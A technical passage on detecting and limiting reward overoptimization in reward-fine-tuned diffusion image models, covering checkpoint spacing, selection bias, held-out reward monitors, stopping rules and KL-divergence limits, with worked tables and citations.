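Comparing methods after equal numbers of steps doesn't separate speed from damage, because a faster method has had more opportunity to exploit the reward model. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes such a trade-off between sample efficiency and overoptimization. Matching the models at the same proxy reward removes most of the speed difference. If r = g + e, as before, two models with the same average r can differ only in how that average divides between quality and error. If other measurements then show that one model is worse in some way, a higher score can't be the reason.

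Models with the same score can differ widely in diversity. Passaro and colleagues measured diversity as the average dissimilarity, according to a vision network, among 64 images for the same prompt. The base model had a diversity of 0.302 on the GenEval prompts. At a GenEval score of about 0.95, diversity was 0.095 for AWM, 0.155 for Flow-GRPO and 0.184 for RAM with β = 3. The AWM and Flow-GRPO figures come from one checkpoint each. Their own method, DFR, adds a term to the reward to keep the outputs varied or close to the base model's, and its best result at that score was 0.218. The fine-tuned models had lost about 28% to 69% of the base model's diversity.

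Stopping at a GenEval score of 0.95 makes the comparison between methods fair, but it doesn't show that 0.95 was a good place to stop. In the RAM runs with β = 1, average diversity fell from 0.302 to 0.179 in the first 30 steps. No seed reached the target before step 100, and most of the diversity loss had happened by then. A trainer who cared about variety would have wanted a much lower target, but couldn't have known that from the GenEval score.

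The choice of target can also determine which method looks better. Suppose method A gives its best images at a LAION score of 6.5 and method B at 7.5. B looks better when the two are matched at 7.5, because A is already past its best, but A may look better if they are matched at 6.5. Someone choosing a method usually wants to know which produces the better model when each stops at its own best point, and neither comparison shows that. Using several targets is fairer than using one, although Passaro and colleagues' two GenEval targets, 0.95 and 0.96, are too close together to help much.

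A target also excludes some models that produce good images. Strong regularization may keep a model below a target of 0.95 while its images stay good, and a comparison at 0.95 then counts that model as a failure. In the hypothetical run, the checkpoint with a score of 6.2 comfortably beats the base model, but a comparison at 6.8 would leave it out.

Zhang and colleagues noted in 2024 that there was little statistical evidence on how well early stopping reduces overoptimization. Matched-score comparisons don't provide this evidence, because they hold the stopping score fixed to study something else.

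### Spacing the checkpoints

A stopping window is useful only if the run saves a checkpoint inside it. If the run saves every s steps, a window w steps wide contains at least ⌊w/s⌋ checkpoints, so a trainer who wants m of them should choose s no larger than w/m. This is difficult because the trainer has to guess w.

Suppose an earlier run with the same reward had a window from step 200 to step 600. The new run may go twice as fast or half as fast, which is a reasonable allowance when a change of seed alone can double the time to a target. If the whole timeline stretches or shrinks with speed, the new window could be as early as steps 100 to 300 or as late as steps 400 to 1,200. The trainer wants at least four evenly spaced checkpoints in the window wherever it falls, which requires a save every 50 steps because the early window is 200 steps wide. Covering the late window means running to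 step 1,200, for a total of 24 checkpoints.

Most of those would be wasted. If the window is late it is also wide, and 50-step spacing would put 17 checkpoints in it. Multiplying the step number by a constant factor q each time works better. The last step of the window is three times the first in every case, so four checkpoints are certain to fall inside if q⁴ = 3, or q ≈ 1.32. Starting at step 100, the saves come at about steps

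100, 132, 173, 228, 300, 395, 520, 684, 900 and 1,185.

This schedule replaces 24 checkpoints with ten. The early window contains five of them, the original window four and the late window four. If the true window begins before step 100, both schedules are likely to miss at least part of it. A first run with an unfamiliar reward or learning rate should therefore save much earlier and more often.

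Frahm and colleagues saved checkpoints after 16, 31, 46, 61, 76, 91 and 100 updates. Their learning rate was 0.00005, which makes intervals of 15 updates reasonable. On this schedule, the ReFL run that went bad after 14 updates, probably at 20 times that learning rate, would have ended before the first save.

LoRA checkpoints are small, so generating and judging the images usually takes more resources than storing the weights. At one image per prompt, the GenEval evaluations of Passaro and colleagues add roughly one image for every five that training generates. One way to reduce this work is to save often but judge only every third or fourth checkpoint, then judge the skipped checkpoints near the best results.

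Going back to an earlier checkpoint is possible only if its file still exists. Hugging Face's AlignProp and DDPO trainers save after every epoch by default but keep only the five most recent checkpoints. By the end of a 100-epoch run, they have deleted the checkpoints from the first 95 epochs, possibly including the whole stopping window. Whoever runs the training should raise that limit before starting.

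### Selection noise

Saving more checkpoints improves the chance of keeping a good one, but it also makes the highest score less reliable. A measured score is the checkpoint's true average plus an error that depends on the prompts and starting noise used in the evaluation. Picking the highest score favours checkpoints whose error was positive.

If k checkpoints are equally good and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed with standard error SE, the highest score exceeds the true value by c_k · SE on average. Here c_k is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.87 for 20 checkpoints. The table applies this formula to human judgments, with 100 comparisons per checkpoint between its image and the base model's. We assume that no checkpoint is better than the base model, and the standard error is five percentage points.

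| Checkpoints compared | Expected excess of the best, in standard errors | Apparent preference for the best |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 53% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 56% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 58% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 59% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 63% |

Even if training had achieved nothing, a trainer who picked the best of 20 checkpoints would typically report that people prefer the new model 59% of the time. The last row is plausible too, since a trainer who tries five learning rates and saves 20 checkpoints from each is choosing among 100.

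The excess shrinks slowly as the sample grows. Reducing the excess in the top score among 20 checkpoints to two percentage points would take about 2,200 comparisons per checkpoint, or 44,000 in all. The trainer can use far fewer comparisons by choosing a checkpoint with the small sample and then measuring it again on new images. The second score has no upward bias because its errors did not affect the choice, and 400 new comparisons would give it a standard error of about 2.5 points.

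Using the same prompts and starting noise for every checkpoint during selection also helps. An unusually easy prompt then raises all the scores without changing the ranking. When the errors of any two checkpoints have correlation ρ, the expected excess shrinks to c_k · SE · √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 halves it. Neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights and often make similar images from the same noise, so correlations that high are plausible late in a run.

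KINESYS shows one way to keep selection and reporting apart. For each request, Frahm and colleagues started five runs with different noise and dropped the weaker ones at the first two checkpoints, leaving two. They then generated one image from every saved checkpoint, each time with the same noise sample, which had not been used in training. They chose the checkpoint whose image scored highest on EditReward. To test this choice, they generated images from five more noise samples for each of the 162 chosen checkpoints. These images averaged 8.91 on EditScore, a different scoring model, compared with 8.93 for the images used in the selection.

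The small drop is good evidence that the chosen weights work with new noise. It is weaker evidence of how much selection had inflated the winning scores, because Frahm and colleagues selected with EditReward but measured the drop with EditScore. An image that won because of an error peculiar to EditReward would get an ordinary EditScore with both the old and the new noise. Using EditReward to score new-noise images from the same 162 checkpoints would have measured the inflation directly.

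KINESYS could reuse the prompt because each set of weights serves a single request. A general text-to-image model has to work on prompts that nobody chose in advance, so the final evaluation needs new prompts as well as new noise. Passaro and colleagues did this only in part. They picked checkpoints using the full test set for each task, then reported drift and diversity on 256 prompts from that same set and 256 from DrawBench, a separate collection. The overlap probably did little harm, because they selected on the task score and reported other quantities, and the DrawBench figures provide a check. If they had reported the GenEval score as the result, it would have been slightly too high.

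Before the run, the trainer should divide the prompts into a training set, a selection set and a reporting set, with different noise seeds for each. The reporting set can be used only once, because choosing another checkpoint after a disappointing score makes those prompts part of the selection. An unbiased score then requires new prompts.

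## Watching a held-out reward model

A held-out reward model, or monitor, might show when the images stop improving, which the score that training maximizes can't. The monitor scores each checkpoint's images but isn't used to update the weights. If it makes different mistakes from the training reward, its score should level off or fall once training mainly exploits the training reward's mistakes. Training on one reward model and scoring with another is called cross-reward evaluation.

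### Scoring the checkpoints

The trainer chooses the monitor and the stopping rule before the run and scores the base model as a baseline. Every checkpoint generates images from the same selection prompts and the same starting noise, and both reward models score them. Reusing the noise makes small changes easier to see. If the change in the monitor's score between neighbouring checkpoints has a standard deviation of 0.6 across prompts, the average change over 400 prompts has a standard error of 0.6/√400 = 0.03.

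The held-out scores should come from images made with the sampler people will use after training. DDPO trains with a sampler that adds fresh noise at every denoising step, but many users generate images without that added noise, which can change the score. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025) tracked the difference every 200 steps of a DDPO run on PickScore and found that it shrank as quality improved. A trainer who monitors only the noisy sampler would therefore misjudge how much the images generated without added noise had changed.

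The most useful plot shows the monitor's score against the proxy reward. Because it leaves out training steps, a slow run and a fast run produce the same curve if their monitor scores change in the same way as the proxy reward rises. Plotting groups of prompts separately also helps, because an average can hide a drop like the one Black and colleagues saw on a single prompt within 25,000 queries.

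### Three stopping rules

Let R_i and M_i be the average proxy and monitor scores at the i-th evaluation.

- The highest-score rule trains to the end of the step budget and keeps the checkpoint with the highest M_i.
- The patience rule stops when p evaluations in a row have failed to beat the best earlier monitor score, and keeps the checkpoint that holds that score.
- The slope rule computes s_i = (M_i − M_{i−k}) / (R_i − R_{i−k}), the monitor's gain per unit of proxy gain over the last k evaluations. It stops when s_i falls below a limit c and keeps checkpoint i − k, where the poor stretch began.

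The next table adds an invented monitor to the hypothetical run from the opening section, with an evaluation every 100 steps and k = 2.

| Training step | Proxy R | Monitor M | Slope s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 20.00 | – |
| 100 | 5.9 | 20.40 | – |
| 200 | 6.2 | 20.64 | 0.91 |
| 300 | 6.5 | 20.62 | 0.37 |
| 400 | 6.8 | 20.86 | 0.37 |
| 500 | 7.1 | 20.91 | 0.48 |
| 600 | 7.4 | 20.94 | 0.13 |
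| 700 | 7.7 | 20.90 | −0.02 |
| 800 | 8.0 | 20.76 | −0.30 |
| 900 | 8.3 | 20.50 | −0.67 |
| 1,000 | 8.5 | 20.15 | −1.22 |

In that run, careful judges liked the checkpoint at step 400 best. The rules give these results:

| Rule | Training ends | Checkpoint kept | Judges prefer it to the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 1,000 | 600 | 58% |
| Patience, p = 1 | 300 | 200 | 61% |
| Patience, p = 2 | 800 | 600 | 58% |
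| Slope, c = 0.25 | 600 | 400 | 66% |

With p = 1, a drop of 0.02 at step 300 ended the run. That drop was less than one standard error, so the rule reacted to noise, and the early stop did little harm only by luck. With p = 2, training continued past the dip, and the rule chose the same checkpoint as the highest-score rule while using 200 fewer training steps.

The slope rule does best here because the limit c suits this series. With c = 0.4 it would have stopped at step 300 and kept step 100, and with c = 0.1 it would have stopped at step 700 and kept step 500. The rule also breaks down when the proxy reward R stalls, because the denominator approaches zero. It therefore makes sense only while R is still clearly rising.

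A little algebra shows where the limit should be. As before, write the proxy as r = g + e, and write the monitor as m = g + f, where f is the monitor's own error. Over a short stretch of training, let the average quality change by ΔG and the proxy's average error by ΔE. If the monitor reproduces a fraction λ of the proxy's growing error, then

s = (ΔG + λΔE) / (ΔG + ΔE).

At the true peak ΔG is zero, so s = λ. The monitor peaks when s = 0, which requires ΔG = −λΔE. If the monitor shares any of the proxy's errors, λ is positive and quality is already falling by then, so the highest-score rule picks a checkpoint that is too late. If λ is zero, the two peaks coincide. If λ is negative, because the monitor penalizes something that the proxy overrates and people don't mind, the monitor peaks too early.

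The best limit is c = λ, once the trainer has put both models on a common scale, for instance by dividing every slope by the slope at the start of the run. Nobody knows λ in advance, but a trainer who has human judgments from an earlier run with the same pair of reward models can use the slope at the checkpoint people liked best.

### The TDPO-R experiments

Zhang and colleagues used cross-reward evaluation as their main measure of overoptimization when testing two of their own policy-gradient methods. TDPO trains a small extra network to estimate a reward for each denoising step, and TDPO-R also resets that network's active neurons every ten epochs. Each run started from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used one of three pairs of reward models.

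| Training reward | Monitor | Training prompts |
|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | ImageReward | 45 animal names |
| HPSv2 | PickScore | 802 prompts from HPSv2's dataset |
| PickScore | HPSv2 | 45 animal names |

The experiments compared TDPO and TDPO-R with AlignProp and with two versions of DDPO, one making 2 updates per epoch and the other 100. A decline or slow rise in the monitor's score, plotted against the training reward, counted as a sign of overoptimization. TDPO and TDPO-R did better than AlignProp and DDPO on all three pairs. The 100-update version of DDPO gained reward faster than the 2-update version but overoptimized more, even though its learning rate was a third as high.

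The advantage also held on prompts the models had not trained on. Zhang and colleagues tried the models trained on the LAION score with eight new animals, including a snail and a jellyfish, and with four prompts that test colour, count, composition and location, such as "A green colored rabbit".

The images give some support to the curves. At a LAION score of about 7, AlignProp's images were all paintings in one fixed style. DDPO's images looked like photographs with similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even when the prompt was "shark". TDPO and TDPO-R produced both paintings and photographs.

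These experiments are good evidence that methods differ in how much a second reward model's score rises for the same training reward, but weaker evidence that this score starts to fall when image quality does. Zhang and colleagues used one random seed, had no human ratings along the run to compare with the curves, and used the curves only to rank methods, not to stop any run. The LAION–ImageReward pair is the most informative of the three because those two models start from different networks.

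### How much of a gain transfers

Clark and colleagues' DRaFT scores roughly measure how much training on PickScore also improves HPSv2 scores. Training with DRaFT-1 on PickScore raised the HPSv2 score from 0.2695 to 0.2875, which is 23% of the gain from training on HPSv2 itself. For DRaFT-LV, the share is 21%.

The two reward models measure somewhat different things, so we can't conclude that the other 77% is overoptimization. The gain from training on HPSv2 is also a poor basis for comparison, because those images were visibly overfit and part of the gain must be error. The transferred gain may contain error too, if PickScore and HPSv2 overrate the same things.

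The results also cover only one checkpoint for each PickScore run, so a score of 0.2875 could come from a run that was still improving or one that had passed its peak. Scores may have plateaued, since DRaFT-LV learns about twice as fast as DRaFT-1 but ended no higher when both were trained on PickScore. To find a stopping point, a trainer needs scores from checkpoints across the whole run. Clark and colleagues did look at checkpoints across a run when they compared early stopping with other remedies. They trained on HPSv2 and monitored the run with PickScore, which they called an approximate measure of overoptimization.

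### Errors that two reward models share

HPSv2 and PickScore are both fine-tuned copies of OpenCLIP-H, an open version of CLIP. Most of their image features come from training before the fine-tuning, so a texture that distorts those features can raise both scores. In the notation above, sharing a starting network probably raises λ.

But it doesn't force the two scores to move together. When Hong and colleagues trained the token-by-token generator Janus-Pro on HPSv2, PickScore showed no consistent upward trend. The LAION score rose along with HPSv2, while the images became oversaturated and matched their prompts less well. A trainer monitoring that run with the LAION predictor would have seen nothing wrong. The problem was that both reward models gave high scores to vivid, striking pictures, a bias that models can acquire from human ratings whatever network they start from.

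Whether their other runs seemed to improve also depended on which score was monitored. Two runs trained on rewards for matching the prompt. One reward came from Grounding DINO, an object detector that looks for the things the prompt names, and the other from a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether the image fits the prompt. In both runs, the reward rose while HPSv2, the LAION score and an image-quality score called DeQA fell. Training on HPSv2 and Grounding DINO together gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the images still looked saturated and unrealistic. The larger version of Janus-Pro behaved similarly.

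A fall in the held-out score also needs interpretation. When *Reward Score Matching* (2026) trained on GenEval, CLIPScore, which measures how closely CLIP's encodings of the image and the prompt agree, rose, but PickScore fell modestly late in training. The paper attributes the fall to GenEval's bias toward simple, unambiguous images and doesn't regard it as reward hacking. That is reasonable if the user mainly wants correct object counts. For someone who wants attractive pictures, the fall is a loss whatever its cause, so the trainer should decide before training how large a drop in the held-out score is acceptable.

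Most reward models score one image at a time, so they don't detect a loss of diversity across images. Passaro and colleagues used ImageReward to monitor a RAM run on GenEval, evaluating every 30 steps. On the GenEval prompts, the ImageReward score rose from 0.84 to 1.12 in the first 30 steps, while much of the diversity disappeared, and reached about 1.2 by step 120. On DrawBench, the score stayed above the base model's throughout. Each picture may well have improved, but the pictures for a given prompt had become much more alike. Passaro and colleagues therefore report held-out rewards but don't use them to measure reward hacking.

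### Images unlike the training data

Reward models learn from images made by existing generators, and fine-tuning makes the diffusion model's images less like those. A reward model can become miscalibrated on unfamiliar images, meaning that a given score gap between two images no longer corresponds to the same probability that people prefer the higher-scoring one. This can happen to the proxy and the monitor together, particularly if both learned from the output of older generators.

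*HPSv3++* (2026) examines this problem in HPSv3, a successor to HPSv2 that starts from a vision-language model instead of CLIP. During a reinforcement learning run, the standard deviation of HPSv3's scores among images for the same prompt fell from 1.07 to 0.82. The paper interprets this as HPSv3 becoming less able to tell good images from bad ones. But the images were also becoming more similar, so even a perfect judge would have given them more similar scores. The smaller spread is a reason to look at the images, but it doesn't establish miscalibration by itself.

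The paper's replacement, also called HPSv3++, receives the stage of the run as an extra input, and its training favours a wide spread of scores. The spread grew from 1.23 to 2.67 over the run, partly because of the extra input. When the researchers kept the images fixed and changed only the stage, the spread for Stable Diffusion 1.5 images still rose from 0.72 to 1.05. Anyone using HPSv3++ as a monitor should hold the stage input constant, because otherwise the scale changes from one checkpoint to the next.

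The same paper also reports several monitors' scores across a series of checkpoints, which is rarer. The researchers trained FLUX.1-dev, a large image generator, for 500 steps with the original HPSv3 as the reward, and scored images from 500 prompts at each checkpoint.

| Training step | HPSv2 | LAION score | CLIPScore | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.277 | 6.00 | 0.2705 | 0.870 |
| 100 | 0.291 | 6.10 | 0.2727 | 0.878 |
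| 200 | 0.302 | 6.16 | 0.2708 | 0.893 |
| 300 | 0.314 | 6.24 | 0.2706 | 0.880 |
| 400 | 0.324 | 6.32 | 0.2690 | 0.870 |
| 500 | 0.329 | 6.51 | 0.2629 | 0.825 |

The highest-score rule selects step 500 with HPSv2 or the LAION predictor, step 200 with GenEval, and step 100 with CLIPScore. HPSv2 starts from a different network than HPSv3, but its score still rose at every evaluation, so a different architecture was not enough to reveal the drop in the GenEval score.

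If each GenEval prompt gives one pass or fail, the fall from 0.893 to 0.825 is about three standard errors and probably real. The difference between steps 100 and 200 is well within the noise. A cautious choice would be step 300, the last checkpoint at which no monitor has fallen below the base model's score.

The choice is harder in a second FLUX run, trained on HPSv3++, because two measures of how well the image matches the prompt conflict. GenEval stayed above 0.90 from step 300 onward while CLIPScore fell from 0.2705 to 0.2459, so the later checkpoints are better than the base model by GenEval but worse by CLIPScore. Monitors sometimes agree, though. HPSv2, the LAION score and GenEval all peaked at step 300 when the researchers trained another generator, Qwen-Image, on HPSv3++.

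Held-out scores often fall in published work on reward fine-tuning. In some runs in *FewStepRL* (2026), which fine-tunes models that need only a few denoising steps, larger gains in training reward came with larger losses on held-out measures. A run like the first FLUX run shows why a trainer can't rely on just any convenient monitor.

### Testing monitors against people

The best published check on defects is Hong and colleagues' set of 202 pairs of clean and damaged images. Besides the familiar reward models, the table includes results for vision-language judges, detectors and image-quality scores.

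| Model | Type | Clean image higher | Tied | Damaged image higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | preference, CLIP-based | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| LAION predictor | aesthetics, CLIP-based | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| ImageReward | preference, BLIP-based | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| DeQA | image quality | 104 | 0 | 98 |
| MANIQA | image quality | 80 | 0 | 122 |
| UnifiedReward | vision-language judge | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| Grounding DINO | object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 |
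| ArtifactReward | artifact detector | 161 | 2 | 39 |

Grounding DINO and UnifiedReward often give both images the same score, but when their scores differ, the clean image scores higher 78% of the time. Ties weaken the trend in an average without reversing it, so monitoring with either model requires more prompts. The LAION predictor and MANIQA are worse, because more prompts only make their wrong result look more certain.

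Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward, which uses a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to judge whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. The score is the probability that the model answers "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". They refined the wording of the question automatically, using about 200 labelled images. The score did not rise meaningfully in any of their runs on the other rewards, so it seems a good candidate for a monitor, though it may be less accurate on a diffusion model's defects.

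For general preferences, HPSv3 agrees with human choices on 76.9% of the pairs in its own dataset's test set and 70.8% of those in GenAI-Bench, another collection of human comparisons. HPSv3++ reaches 86.7% and 76.3%, but does slightly worse on two older benchmarks.

Accuracy around 71% is enough to compare checkpoints if the errors are random. Suppose people would prefer checkpoint B to checkpoint A on 60% of prompts, and the monitor disagrees with the human preference on a random 29% of them. It then scores B higher on 0.60 × 0.71 + 0.40 × 0.29 = 54% of prompts. That is about two standard errors above an even split with 500 prompts, and nearly four with 2,000. But overoptimization produces systematic errors, which a larger sample doesn't remove.

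In *HPSv3++*, twelve annotators compared two versions of Qwen-Image on 100 prompts, one trained on HPSv3++ and the other on HPSv3. They preferred the HPSv3++ version 77.5% of the time. That version also had higher HPSv2 and LAION scores at every checkpoint after the start. These results are encouraging, but they concern a choice between two training rewards. None of these tests had people compare the checkpoint that a monitor picked with the ones before and after it.

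### Choosing a more independent monitor

The trainer can choose a monitor based on the known weaknesses of the training reward. For a run on HPSv2, ImageReward is a better first monitor than PickScore because it is built on a different network. ImageReward also did better than HPSv2 on the 202 pairs, but it still scored the damaged image higher in 62 of them, so it makes sense to add a model that performs a different task.

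An object detector checks whether the right things appear in the right numbers and places, but it can't judge style and may favour plain compositions. A vision-language judge can answer broader questions, but it can also be fooled, as Black and colleagues found by accident when a number written in the picture was enough to satisfy a vision-language reward. ArtifactReward detects flaws such as bent rackets and duplicated limbs. Adding it to the HPSv2 reward raised GPT-4o's realism score for the images from 0.45 to 0.58, but a detector used in training can't serve as an independent check on the same run.

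If an earlier run collapsed, the trainer can test a candidate monitor by using it to score images from the collapsed checkpoint and from the base model. A monitor that scores the collapsed images higher should be dropped, however well it predicts preferences elsewhere.

Labelled pairs allow a more exact test of whether two reward models make independent errors. HPSv2 was wrong on 94 of the 202 pairs and ImageReward on 62. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 94 × 62 / 202 ≈ 29 pairs, and ImageReward would avoid about two thirds of HPSv2's errors. If the number of shared errors were close to 62, HPSv2 would be making nearly all of ImageReward's mistakes, and ImageReward would avoid only about a third of HPSv2's. Once both models have scored the same pairs, the calculation takes a few lines of code, and it is better evidence about independence than the names of the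 architectures.

### Evidence from language models

Language-model researchers have tested a related stopping rule for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses by raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. The rule is to compute the DPO loss on held-out pairs and keep the checkpoint where it is lowest. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, found that this rule picks a suboptimal checkpoint. In their DPO runs, the win rate against the initial model rose for the first few epochs and then dropped considerably.

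The DPO result applies only partly here. DPO's evaluation loss is computed on fixed responses, in this case written by other language models, so it doesn't measure the quality of what the trained model now generates. A held-out reward model avoids that weakness because it scores new images from each checkpoint. The result applies more closely to diffusion models trained directly on preference pairs, where someone might well stop on validation loss. It is still a reason to check any held-out curve against actual outputs, even when the curve has a clear best point. The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2, where a language model is the judge, so they are themselves a kind of held-out score.

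*Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) ranks checkpoints without a monitor, using the rewards in the training log for only the examples on which the model was most uncertain. On mathematical reasoning tasks, this matched or beat selection on validation data. A program can check the answers to mathematical problems, so a high reward on a hard problem usually means a correct solution. With a learned image reward, the same method would pick the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward on difficult prompts, and the proxy's errors would still affect the choice.

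### When the monitor becomes a second proxy

A monitor becomes somewhat less useful each time it influences a decision. Choosing one checkpoint from a single run does little harm beyond the selection noise discussed earlier. But a trainer who tries thirty combinations of learning rate, prompts and method, and keeps the one with the best monitor score, is optimizing that score by hand.

New prompts and fresh noise don't correct this. Suppose the true quality of the thirty models varies with variance σ_g², and the monitor's systematic error varies independently with variance σ_f². If both are normally distributed, the expected share of the winner's apparent advantage that is real is

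σ_g² / (σ_g² + σ_f²).

If true quality and monitor error have equal variances, half of the winner's advantage is error. Changing the prompts won't remove that error, because the monitor scores the kind of picture the model makes too highly. Late in tuning, the remaining settings often have similar true quality, so σ_g² shrinks and even less of the advantage is real.

The remedy is to reserve another reward model, preferably one that passed the tests for independence, and use it only at the end, to score the finalists. If the winner scores well ahead on the monitor but no differently on the reserved model, the tuning has probably found a weakness in the monitor. The trainer can check this with a few hundred human comparisons between the winner and an ordinary run, which cost far less than judging all thirty runs.

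## Stopping at a limit on divergence or lost diversity

A trainer can measure how far the model has moved from the base model, or how similar its images have become, and end the run when either measure passes a preset limit. This avoids relying on held-out reward models, which can share the training reward's mistakes. But neither method measures quality, so the limit is hard to choose.

### Thresholds and penalties

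The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p_θ ‖ p_0) = E_{x∼p_θ}[log p_θ(x) − log p_0(x)].

Here p_θ(x) and p_0(x) are the probabilities of image x under the fine-tuned and base models, and the average is over images generated by the fine-tuned model. KL is zero when the two models are identical, and is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

A divergence threshold κ leaves training alone until the KL passes κ, then ends the run. A KL penalty instead changes what training maximizes, from the average reward to

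E[r] − γ · KL(p_θ ‖ p_0).

The run continues, but the coefficient γ sets how much reward the model must gain to justify moving further away. If training maximized this objective perfectly, it would end at

p*(x) ∝ p_0(x) · exp(r(x)/γ).

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use this formula to show how reward hacking can occur despite a penalty. If the base model is equally likely to produce two equally good images, but the reward model overrates one by 0.1, then with γ = 0.1 the overrated image becomes e^(0.1/0.1) ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the other. A larger γ reduces this distortion but doesn't eliminate it.

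### Measuring divergence cheaply

Computing the exact probability of a finished image is impractical, but comparing two models one denoising step at a time is easy. A stochastic sampler adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ_t at each step. Starting from the same x_t, the fine-tuned and base models add the same amount of noise and differ only in the mean, so the KL for that step is

KL_t = b_t² ‖ε_θ(x_t, c, t) − ε_0(x_t, c, t)‖² / (2σ_t²).

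Here ε_0 is the base model's noise estimate, and b_t is the sampler's constant from the denoising formula given earlier. Summing KL_t over the steps and averaging over many images from the fine-tuned model gives the KL between whole denoising paths. This is an upper bound on the KL between finished images, because different paths can lead to the same image. The measurement takes one extra network call per denoising step. In a LoRA run, switching off the added matrices recovers the base model, so no second copy is needed in memory.

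A deterministic sampler has σ_t = 0, which makes the formula divide by zero. The path KL is infinite even when the two models' images are almost indistinguishable. The trainer can instead monitor the average squared difference between the noise predictions,

D = E‖ε_θ(x_t, c, t) − ε_0(x_t, c, t)‖².

*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the equivalent for flow models, which predict a velocity instead of noise. Its method, CRD, adds fresh noise to finished images and compares the two models' predictions on the noised images. This takes only one noise level per image, so it avoids retracing the whole generation.

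D depends on the size of the image array and the weight given to each noise level, so a limit on D can't be converted into a limit on path KL. D also depends on classifier-free guidance, a common technique that strengthens the prompt's influence by amplifying the difference between predictions made with and without the prompt. CRD trains its model to generate without guidance but measures its distance from the guided base model, because the unguided base model is much weaker. If CRD used the unguided base model instead, a fine-tuned model that had only learned to imitate guidance would seem to have diverged a lot.

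### Where to put the limit

The best-known study of how true quality changes with KL concerns language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judgment. They trained and tested smaller reward models on 100,000 pairs of responses labelled by the gold model. They then fine-tuned language models against the smaller reward models and tracked the gold model's score.

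Under reinforcement learning, the gain in gold reward over the initial model followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d = √KL.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak:

α − β log d − β = 0, so d* = exp(α/β − 1) and the best KL is exp(2α/β − 2).

The exponential makes the best KL very sensitive to the constants. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the best KL is about 403 nats, and raising β to 0.30 lowers it to about 106. To place the limit within a factor of two of the best KL, a trainer needs to know α/β to within about 0.35, or 9% when the ratio is 4.

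A wrong limit loses less of the gain than this suggests. Stopping at c times the best distance gives c(1 − log c) times the maximum gain. The next table shows the fraction of the maximum gain that each limit would keep.

| KL limit | If β is really 0.25 | If β is really 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 403 | 100% | 65% |
| 106 | 86% | 100% |

Stopping above the best KL by some factor loses more quality than stopping below it by the same factor, so a trainer who is unsure should choose the lower limit. According to the formula, the model is back at its starting quality at about 7.4 times the best KL.

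Estimating the constants requires gold scores, which an ordinary run lacks. Gao and colleagues found that α hardly changed with the size of the reward model, while β fell as the reward model grew, so larger reward models allowed more movement before quality declined. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the same formula to language models trained without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's win rates in place of gold scores. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic fit. These results support the shape of the curve, but the constants are specific to the language models and rewards studied.

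For an image generator, the trainer could fit the constants to an earlier run whose checkpoints people had judged. Dividing the formula by d gives R/d = α − β log d, a straight line in log d. The fit should leave out the earliest checkpoints, because the formula has an infinite slope at d = 0 and Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds there. It also needs checkpoints from after the peak, since it is hard to locate the peak from the early part of the curve.

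A limit found this way may carry over to a larger base model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL. But the limit probably won't carry over to another training method. Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL both to improve the gold score and to overoptimize. Some changes to a model add KL without affecting the reward, while small, targeted changes can alter its behaviour a lot. A limit from a DDPO run is therefore a poor guide for DRaFT, which follows the reward's gradient directly.

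Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. If that holds for a diffusion model, KL would rise by about 74% between saves on the checkpoint schedule suggested earlier, which multiplies the step number by 1.32 each time. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, overshooting the best KL by that much would lose about 5% of the gain. Saving checkpoints more often would therefore help much less than estimating the limit better.

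### Does a KL penalty act like early stopping?

Gao and colleagues also trained with several penalty strengths and found that the gold score depended only on a run's KL. A stronger penalty made the score settle earlier, at a point that a run without the penalty also passed through, an effect they compared to early stopping. At a given KL, the penalized runs had higher proxy scores but no higher gold scores. If this holds generally, stopping at a KL threshold gives the same quality as using a penalty and saves the computation that would follow.

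They also warned that the result might be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. DDPO's developers still relied on it when they chose checkpoints by eye instead of adding a penalty. That was reasonable given the evidence available in 2023, but they did not test the equivalence on images.

Later results on images make the equivalence doubtful, though none is conclusive. Zhu and colleagues list two versions of Flow-GRPO that both score 0.95 on GenEval. The version with a KL penalty has an ImageReward score of 1.03 and a PickScore of 22.37, while the version without it has 0.44 and 21.16. The base model has 0.87 and 22.34. The penalized run looks much better for a trainer who needs a GenEval score of 0.95.

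But Gao and colleagues compared runs at equal KL, whereas these two runs are matched on the training score. Gao's penalized runs reached a given proxy score with less KL, which past the peak would mean higher gold reward. Both findings could therefore be true. An earlier checkpoint from the unpenalized run might also have produced good images at a lower GenEval score. The comparison still shows that stopping at the same training score can't replace the penalty.

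He and colleagues report another comparison with DiffusionNFT, again trained on GenEval. When they used a penalty, its coefficient was 0.04. Higher is better for every score.

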